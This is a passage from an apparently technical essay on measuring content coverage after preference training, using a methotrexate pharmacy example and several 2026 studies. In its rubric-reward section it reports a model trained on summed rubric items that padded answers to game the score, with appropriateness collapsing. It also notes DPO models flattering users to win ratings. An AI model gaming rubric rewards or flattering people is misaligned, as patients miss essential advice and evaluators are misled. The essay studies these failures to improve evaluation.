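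The third result needs careful interpretation because a model can fail a question for reasons unrelated to what it knows. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that six of eight base models solved no tasks in a tool-use test when prompted in the chat format of their post-trained counterparts. With a plainer prompt and a more lenient reading of their replies, the average share of tasks that the eight models solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 15% to 49%. A developer should therefore try several wordings before concluding that a fact is gone.

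### Problems solved at least once

Most studies of repeated sampling count solved problems, because a program can check each attempt. Oh and colleagues ran 14 open base models and their post-trained counterparts on three tests of tool use, with 128 attempts at each task. Post-training here means everything the developers did after pre-training, which they haven't fully disclosed. In one test, the model has to buy a specified product on a simulated shopping site. On a single attempt, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model succeeded about 18% of the time before post-training and 40% after it. Over 128 attempts, the tasks divided as follows.

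| Shopping tasks | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made the model more reliable, but the share of tasks it solved at least once fell from 87.6% to 56.0%. This resembles Model B, which has more points that it always includes than Model A does, but also more points that it always omits.

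Whether post-training helps depends on the number of attempts and the size of the model. Detailed results for eight of the model pairs on the three tests allow 24 comparisons. With one attempt, the post-trained model did better in all 24, but with 32 attempts, the base model did better in 12. It was ahead in eight of the nine comparisons for models with 31 to 35 billion parameters, but in only four of the 15 for smaller models. On the shopping test, the largest Gemma base model overtook its post-trained version after about three attempts, while the smallest had not overtaken its own after 128.

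Oh and colleagues summarise the effect with a score for how much a model gains from retries:

$$S(K) = \frac{a_K-\bar a}{1-a_1},$$

where $a_k$ is sampling coverage at $k$ attempts and $\bar a$ is the average of $a_1$ to $a_{K-1}$. The sharpening tax is the base model's score minus the post-trained model's. For the smallest models it was often negative at up to 8 attempts, meaning that the post-trained version gained more from retries. At 128 attempts it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model and test.

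A positive tax doesn't always mean that the model can solve fewer problems. Suppose a base model solves 50% of tasks on one attempt and 90% within two, while the post-trained model solves the same 90% on the first attempt and gains nothing from a second. The scores at two attempts are 0.8 and 0, so the tax is 0.8, even though both models reach 90%. For the same reason, Model A and Model B should be compared on pooled coverage itself, not on how much it rises with more answers.

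In a smaller experiment, Oh and colleagues did the training themselves, applying reinforcement learning to an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Its single-attempt success rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 128 attempts fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. Much of this loss was avoidable. When they sampled more randomly on hard puzzles during training and less randomly on easy ones, single-attempt success reached 61.1% and the share solved at least once was 69.7%. Raising the temperature only when the model is in use worked less well, because it increased sampling coverage but lowered single-attempt accuracy. A higher temperature could likewise inflate pooled coverage in a test, so the developer should sample at the temperature that will be used for patients' answers.

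### Losses from supervised training alone

The 14 model pairs can't show which stage of post-training narrowed the range of solved tasks. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, isolated supervised fine-tuning by training OLMo-3 7B, an open base model, on one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets. They looked at problems that the base model had between a 5% and a 95% chance of solving at least once in 16 attempts. For each problem, they converted the single-attempt success rate $p$ into an estimated chance of success within 16 attempts, $f(p) = 1-(1-p)^{16}$. They added up all the decreases after fine-tuning, added up all the increases separately, and divided the decreases by the increases:

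$$\rho_{16} = \frac{\sum_i \big[f(p_i^{\text{base}})-f(p_i^{\text{sup}})\big]_+}{\sum_i \big[f(p_i^{\text{sup}})-f(p_i^{\text{base}})\big]_+},$$

where $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A ratio above 1 means that supervised training lost more sampling coverage than it gained on these problems.

An example with two invented problems shows how this can happen while accuracy improves. The base model solves each problem 10% of the time, so it has an 81% chance of solving either one within 16 attempts. After fine-tuning, it solves one 50% of the time and the other 2% of the time, which raises average accuracy from 10% to 26%. The chance of solving the improved problem within 16 attempts can rise only 19 points, to nearly 100%, while the chance for the other falls 54 points, to 28%, so the loss is 2.9 times the gain.

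In 11 of the 18 combinations of training data and test, the ratio was above 1, so supervised training can cause a loss without preference training. The ratio probably makes supervised training look somewhat worse than it is, because it excludes problems that the base model almost never solved, where fine-tuning could only have helped. It also estimates success within 16 attempts from single-attempt accuracy.

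To remedy this, Malladi and colleagues stop training on the examples the model has improved on most since training began, and concentrate on the rest. This raised the measured success rate within 16 attempts in 15 of the 18 combinations, in one case from 24% to 41%. The effects on single-attempt accuracy were mixed. Models trained this way also scored 1.2 to 3.9 points higher on a single attempt after later reinforcement learning.

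The same ratio would work for a coverage rubric if required points replaced problems, and the supervised and preference-trained versions replaced the base and supervised ones. The pharmacists should calculate it for both training stages. If supervised training had already made the advice on alcohol rare, a small further decline during preference training could remove it from the pool, and pharmacists who measured only the second stage would attribute the whole loss to preference training.

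An ordinary validation loss may not warn them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a model's coverage profile as

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the distribution that the training answers come from and $\hat\pi$ is the trained model. It is the share of those answers that the model makes at least $N$ times too unlikely, so a lower value is better. If experts would write a certain answer 20% of the time and the model writes it 1% of the time, the ratio is 20. The answer counts as neglected at $N=10$ but not at $N=50$, where more attempts are available to find it.

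Their main result is that training on next-token prediction tends to produce a good coverage profile, and does so faster than it reduces the usual loss on new data. That loss, summed over a whole answer, tends to grow with the answer's length, but their guarantee for coverage does not depend on length in this way. They also prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for success when a user samples many answers and keeps the best. In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, however, coverage sometimes got worse during training while the model's overall fit to the data kept improving. A developer who chooses the supervised copy with the lowest loss could therefore choose one that has already become less likely to produce some good answers.

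The theorem treats each answer as a whole. In the profile, two answers that both give the weekly schedule are unrelated, and one could become very rare without any loss of content. The warning about validation loss still applies to content coverage, but the guarantee does not.

### Supervised and preference-trained versions compared directly

None of these results isolates DPO. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, provide that comparison for models that translate a question into formal logic and check it with a solver. They trained a supervised version, then ran DPO on it, and gave each version four attempts at 7,254 problems. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model:

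| Version | Average attempt correct | At least one of four correct | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| After DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

Both versions solved 7,213 of the problems at least once. The DPO version also solved 25 that the supervised version never solved, but never solved 8 that the supervised version had, so the model became more consistent without a measurable loss of sampling coverage.

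This counts against the idea that preference training must narrow what a model can do, but the test had little room to detect a loss. The supervised version already solved all but 33 problems within four attempts. Many questions were also multiple choice, and four random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 68% of the time. The preference pairs favoured correct, well-supported reasoning over failed or weakly supported reasoning, so they trained nearly the same ability that the test measured, which is not true of pairs that teach warmth. The method is the most useful part for the pharmacists. Ganguly and colleagues list which problems each version solved, and it would be just as easy to list which required points each version ever mentions.

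### Less variety without less content

Preference training often makes a model's answers more alike, which could be mistaken for a loss of content. Ten answers that all contain the same 18 of 20 points may have almost no variety, but their pooled coverage is still 90%.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, measured variety in summaries by sampling 16 for each of 500 prompts. They compared the summaries' phrases and meanings and checked how often pairs contradicted or implied each other. None of these measures shows whether a summary contains what it should. Scoring the same 16 summaries against a rubric would give pooled coverage with little extra work.

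Their results on unfamiliar material are more informative about changed habits. A Llama model given supervised training on summaries of Reddit posts beat the reference summary 60% of the time on Reddit but only 36% of the time on news. Adding news examples to the supervised training raised the news figure to 57%. Missing knowledge probably didn't cause the original gap, because the article to be summarised is in the prompt. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the model hadn't learned the structure and style of news summaries. The pharmacists could also put the methotrexate leaflet in the prompt as a further check. If the preference-trained model still leaves out the weekly schedule, lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

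Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, argue that simple measures of variety are unfair to fine-tuned models, which usually write longer answers. They measure entropy, which is higher when the next token is harder to predict. In base models, longer answers tend to have lower entropy per token, a sign of repetition. In fine-tuned models, this negative correlation moves towards positive, even though total entropy generally falls. After adjusting for length, task and model family, they find that entropy per token is nearly three times as strongly correlated with variety of meaning.

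Cheng and colleagues use "information" to mean unpredictability, so their finding is barely relevant to content coverage. A model could offer reassurance in ten unpredictable ways and never mention the dose. A standard safety warning is valuable even though it is almost entirely predictable. They also compare base models with fine-tuned ones, not a supervised model with the same model after preference training. Their caution about length does apply to pooled answers, because ten long answers have more room for required points than ten short ones.

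*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) comes closest to testing pooled content. The researchers asked whether a single answer from an aligned chat model combines what a base model spreads over several answers. Their two sets of open-ended questions included 434 on disputed topics. On these, answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 grew from 37 words to 412 after alignment and became more similar to one another. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model usually presented both sides.

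To look for lost content, Lake and colleagues took five base-model answers to each of 50 broader questions. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat model's answer covered each one and, separately, how helpful each base answer was. Base answers with material missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, and the chat answer tended to cover most of what the helpful ones contained. They conclude that alignment mostly removed poor material and combined the useful material into longer answers. If so, a single answer can cover more even as variety across answers falls.

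This is encouraging, but it may not apply to a specialist that learns a warmer tone without writing longer answers. Llama 2's alignment also included supervised training, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The ratings could also fail to reflect the most important omissions, because GPT-4 judged each base answer's helpfulness as a whole. A rambling answer with one vital warning could score badly, and losing that warning would then look harmless. In Fox and colleagues' work on clinical notes, judges who gave overall marks often failed to notice missing facts.

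Lake and colleagues also tested whether prompting alone could make the base model answer like the chat model. The most successful prompts included example answers and a summary of the chat model's answer. With these prompts, on the 50 broader questions, the best of five base-model answers shared 33% of its distinct words with the chat answer, almost the same as the 34% that two chat answers shared with each other. They take this as evidence that alignment brings out abilities that the base model already has. But a summary can supply the content as well as prompt the model to recall it. If the pharmacists' prompt includes a summary that says "weekly dosing", a correct answer shows only that the model can repeat it. A prompt that asks about "how and when to take the tablets" would better test what the model retains.

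## When a higher coverage score is not a better answer

Long answers have an advantage even when a developer scores answers one at a time. Each extra sentence is another chance to meet a rubric item, so preference training that makes a model wordier could raise its coverage score without making it better at choosing what to say.

Even small differences in length are associated with differences in what people prefer. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries compared four chat models without knowing which was which. One was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and two others were versions of it trained with DPO on ratings from an earlier study that included these participants. One of those two was also trained to match each participant's tastes. The starting model's first replies averaged 306 characters, and those of the two trained models averaged 355, about eight words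 more.

Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57, so 49 additional characters would multiply them by about 1.25. The ordinary DPO model's odds of being chosen were 1.31 times the starting model's, and the personalised model's were 1.46 times. On this rough calculation, length could account for most of the ordinary model's advantage and a little over half of the personalised model's. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, both advantages shrank, but the personalised model still had a significant lead.

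They measured preference, not coverage, and Meta had already done preference training on their starting model. The extra text may also have been useful, since the trained models' replies were more specific, and specific replies earned higher ratings even after adjustment for length. But the trained models also flattered people more, which raised ratings too.

In a coverage test, a difference in answer length can hide or exaggerate a loss of coverage from preference training. Suppose the pharmacists' supervised model covers 80% of the required points in 150 words, and the preference-trained model covers 80% in 200. The scores are equal, but if the first 150 words of the new answers cover only 72%, the model now gives less content for the same amount of reading, and the extra 50 words make up the difference in score. If the answers had instead shrunk to 110 words and coverage had fallen to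 74%, much of the loss might come from a tendency to write shorter answers, which an instruction could reverse.

### Adjusting for length

The simplest correction is to give both versions the same length limit, such as 150 words, so that neither can gain by writing more than that. But their lengths may still differ, because a model that tends to write 100 words will still write 100. The limit also cuts off whatever comes last, which in the full methotrexate answer is the list of warning signs. The developer could instead ask both versions for about 150 words, but patients won't include that instruction in their questions.

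Another option, counting points per hundred words, rewards a model for stopping early. The full methotrexate answer makes five points in 53 words, or about 9 per hundred. An answer that says only "Use reliable contraception" makes one point in three words, or 33 per hundred, so it would score more than three times as high even though it omits the weekly schedule.

The developer could also use regression, as Kirk and colleagues did for preference. A simple version for coverage is

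$$\text{coverage}_i = a + b\,V_i + c\,L_i,$$

where $V_i$ is 1 if the preference-trained model wrote answer $i$ and 0 if the supervised model did, $L_i$ is the answer's length in words, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are numbers fitted to the data. The estimate of $b$ is the difference between the versions at equal length. If training shortens answers by 40 words and each word is worth 0.1 points of coverage, a 4-point loss becomes a $b$ of zero. The patient still misses those points. Training caused the shorter answers, so the regression has removed part of the effect that the developer wanted to measure. Including a point also takes words, which means that adjusting for length partly adjusts for coverage itself. And if one version's answers are nearly all longer than the other's, the comparison at equal length is mostly extrapolation.

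The uncorrected score should therefore be the main result, and the corrections can help to explain a change in it.

### Credit for naming an item

An answer can also meet a rubric item without helping the reader. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited a small model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recorded how each edit changed a rubric score. The score was a weighted sum over separate items, much like the coverage formula.

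| Edit to the answer | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|
| Add correct material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

An answer could therefore lose its most important advice, gain a name and score higher. This is partly because the medical rubrics had around 30 items per question, so each item counted for little. The wording of the items probably also matters. "Blood tests and folic acid are also relevant" would earn credit under the item "Mentions blood tests" but not under "Tells the patient to keep blood-test appointments".

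The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to maximise such a score, using reinforcement learning rather than DPO and rubrics from a separate collection. They tested the result on HealthBench in two ways. The coverage column below shows the score on criteria written for each question. The appropriateness column shows the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or leaves it hard to find in the text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

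| Version | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Trained on the sum of the items | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| The same, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Trained on the same items in groups, with credit only for complete groups | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |

Coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for the case. Length can't fully explain the drop in appropriateness, because shortening the answers by 42% barely improved it.

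According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) had seen a similar reversal and blamed rubrics that leave out important failings. The grouping result suggests that adding up separate items also contributes to the reversal, at least in medicine, because grouping didn't change the items' wording. In science, grouping alone helped much less. Fuller answers don't have to be worse, though. Supervised training on answers with high rubric scores raised both coverage and appropriateness, with appropriateness reaching 66.3.

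The science results show how much a verdict can depend on the way a judge is asked. Shown pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the rubric-trained model in 262 of 300 pairs. But when it checked those preferred answers for needless or repeated material, they passed 0–1% of the time, compared with 35–42% for the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek seems to have weighted the extra completeness more heavily than the padding. GPT-5.6-luna, judging the same kind of pairs, preferred the untrained model in 151 and the trained one in 15, with no stable preference in the rest. In medicine, both judges favoured the untrained model. No clinicians took part in these comparisons, so the results can't settle which judge's preferences were better.

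Preference training for warmth doesn't specifically reward a model for covering rubric items, so this kind of padding is less of a threat to the pharmacists' first test. It becomes a threat if they find a loss and try to repair it by training on the rubric. The model would learn whichever items are easiest to satisfy, and those items would stop being a fair sample of what a good answer needs. If the reward included the weekly schedule, the model might always state the schedule, but the pharmacists could infer little from that about whether it had also stopped leaving out other things.

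New items in the same style may not be enough, because the coverage score was still misleading on HealthBench even though its criteria were not used in training. The pharmacists would need new prompts and new items, and a separate check on whether the answers are clear and suited to the patient.

### Clinicians who disagree about breadth

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal et al., 2026) also used rubric scores as a reward, to train an 8-billion-parameter model that advises on hospital patients. For each patient, a language model with access to the records from after the point of decision wrote a question, a reference answer and a rubric. The trained model was given only the records up to that point.

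On new patients, CLR-voyance scored 80.9% for completeness, 21.4 points more than GPT-5. Its answers were also nearly three times as long, at about 8,300 characters against 3,000. Per thousand characters, GPT-5 scored higher, with about 20 points to CLR-voyance's 10. Neither comparison is entirely fair, since only CLR-voyance had trained on rubrics of this kind.

Blind comparisons by doctors provide a more independent test. Two orthopaedic surgeons judging spine cases preferred CLR-voyance to GPT-5 in 85.6% of their verdicts, while two family doctors judging cases involving obesity preferred it in 48.0%. The family doctors often disagreed, picking the same winner in only 27 of 108 comparisons with GPT-5. They chose GPT-5 in 17 of those 27.

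One of the surgeons wanted a decision-support tool to list every possibility, because "missing something is medical negligence", while one of the family doctors wanted the answer first and thought it unwise to order as many tests as possible when resources are limited. The family-medicine comments on individual answers also included complaints about unnecessary antibiotics, and Nagar and colleagues list aggressive treatment for suspected heart attacks among the recurring faults.

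These comments come from very few people. One family doctor wrote 275 of the 387 comments in the study, and the other family doctor wrote one. The two specialties also judged different patients, so the cases may explain some of the difference. Still, both positions are reasonable, because a surgeon who uses the list as a prompt can skip what doesn't apply, but a junior doctor or a patient might act on all of it.

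Broad answers also sometimes left out essential content. Several comments describe answers that proposed new medicines without mentioning those the patient had already been prescribed, an omission that could lead to a dangerous interaction.

### Readers who prefer a less complete report

In the 2026 TREC evaluation of systems that search documents and write cited reports, human assessors sometimes preferred the less complete report. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, describe seven systems their team entered, including one built on GPT-5.6-Sol and one built on GLM-5, an open model. On a topic about school safety, the GLM-5 report covered 25% of the vital points and the GPT report covered 75%. Yet the GLM-5 report won 13 of its 14 side-by-side comparisons, while the GPT report won 6, tied 2 and lost 6. Since the GPT report lost only 6 times, at least 7 of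 the GLM-5 report's wins must have been against other systems' reports.

This topic is an extreme case. The table gives the wider pattern for the same two systems.

| | First batch (17 topics) | Second batch (25 topics) |
|---|---|---|
| What assessors did | Compared reports as a whole | Listed facts from the documents, then compared reports |
| Vital points covered by GPT system | 89.2% | 68.4% |
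| Vital points covered by GLM-5 system | 85.3% | 55.0% |
| System that assessors favoured | GLM-5, on 13 of 17 topics ($p = 0.006$) | GPT, but not significantly ($p = 0.11$) |

In the first batch, the typical gap in vital coverage was about 4 points, so the assessors usually gave up much less content than in the school-safety example. The gap was larger in the second batch, where the assessors leaned towards the more complete system. Assessors who have just listed the facts may be more likely to notice a missing one. But the topics changed along with the procedure, so the procedure may not explain the shift in preference.

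Zendel and colleagues looked for other explanations for the preference. The GLM-5 reports in the first batch were shorter, at 805 words on average against 951, and much easier to read, but neither difference predicted which topics had the strongest preference. Something else about the reports, such as structure or tone, may have mattered more.

In their data, longer reports on the same topic also tended to cover more, with an average correlation of 0.42 in the first batch and 0.72 in the second when a language model had drawn up the list of facts. Length may not have caused the higher scores, because the better systems may have written more.

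A preference for a less complete answer doesn't show that the missing content was unimportant. Many patients would probably prefer a methotrexate answer that reassures them but omits the weekly dosing schedule, because they wouldn't know anything was missing. Human preference is better evidence that an answer is pleasant and usable than that it is safe to follow.

### When leaving something out is good judgement

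A pharmacist with ten minutes for a nervous patient covers only part of the leaflet, because someone who hears thirty warnings may remember none of them. A list of every possible test can also lead to tests that do harm. If preference training teaches a model to select in the same way, a lower coverage score could indicate improvement. Lake and colleagues found that alignment mostly removed unhelpful material, which gives this objection some support, as does the family doctor's request for the main answer first.

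The objection is strongest against a rubric that requires every point worth making. A developer can answer much of the objection by scoring required points, optional points, harmful additions and redundancy separately. In the invented example below, half of the rubric's items are required and half are optional.

| | Supervised | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required points present | 80% | 80% | 72% |
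| Optional points present | 60% | 35% | 35% |
| All points together | 70% | 57.5% | 53.5% |
| Answers with a harmful addition | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Answers free of needless material | 40% | 75% | 75% |

With one combined score, both new versions seem to have lost a lot, and the gap between them looks small. The separate scores show that Version A kept all of its required content and became safer and more concise, while Version B also lost 8 points of required content.

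Checks for redundancy can't replace checks for required content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested one general item that asked whether an answer stayed in scope and suited the person asking. The judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on this item. The failure rate rose to 81.7% when the researchers added rubric terms to the answers, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence. The item was good at detecting extra material but rarely detected the loss of the main advice.

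The objection is still partly right, because what counts as required can depend on the patient. Advice on contraception may be essential for one person and pointless for another. Experts can handle this with conditional items, for example by requiring the advice only if the prompt describes someone who could conceive or father a child. They may also disagree about an item, as the surgeons and family doctors probably would about a long list of diagnoses. The developer can then report the result with and without that item.

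A model may also leave something out because it is asking a question first. One of the physicians' criteria for the feverish baby accepts an answer that asks for the details needed to decide whether the baby needs emergency care. A rubric that scores only the first reply would count the postponed advice as missing. Scoring the whole conversation would be fairer, though anything the patient needs to hear at once should still count as missing if the first reply omits it.

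Required points can also be present but hard to find. In another answer from the same study, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. That answer would get full credit on an ordinary coverage item. For the few points that must come early, the pharmacists could add an item about position, such as "States the weekly schedule before any general information about the drug".
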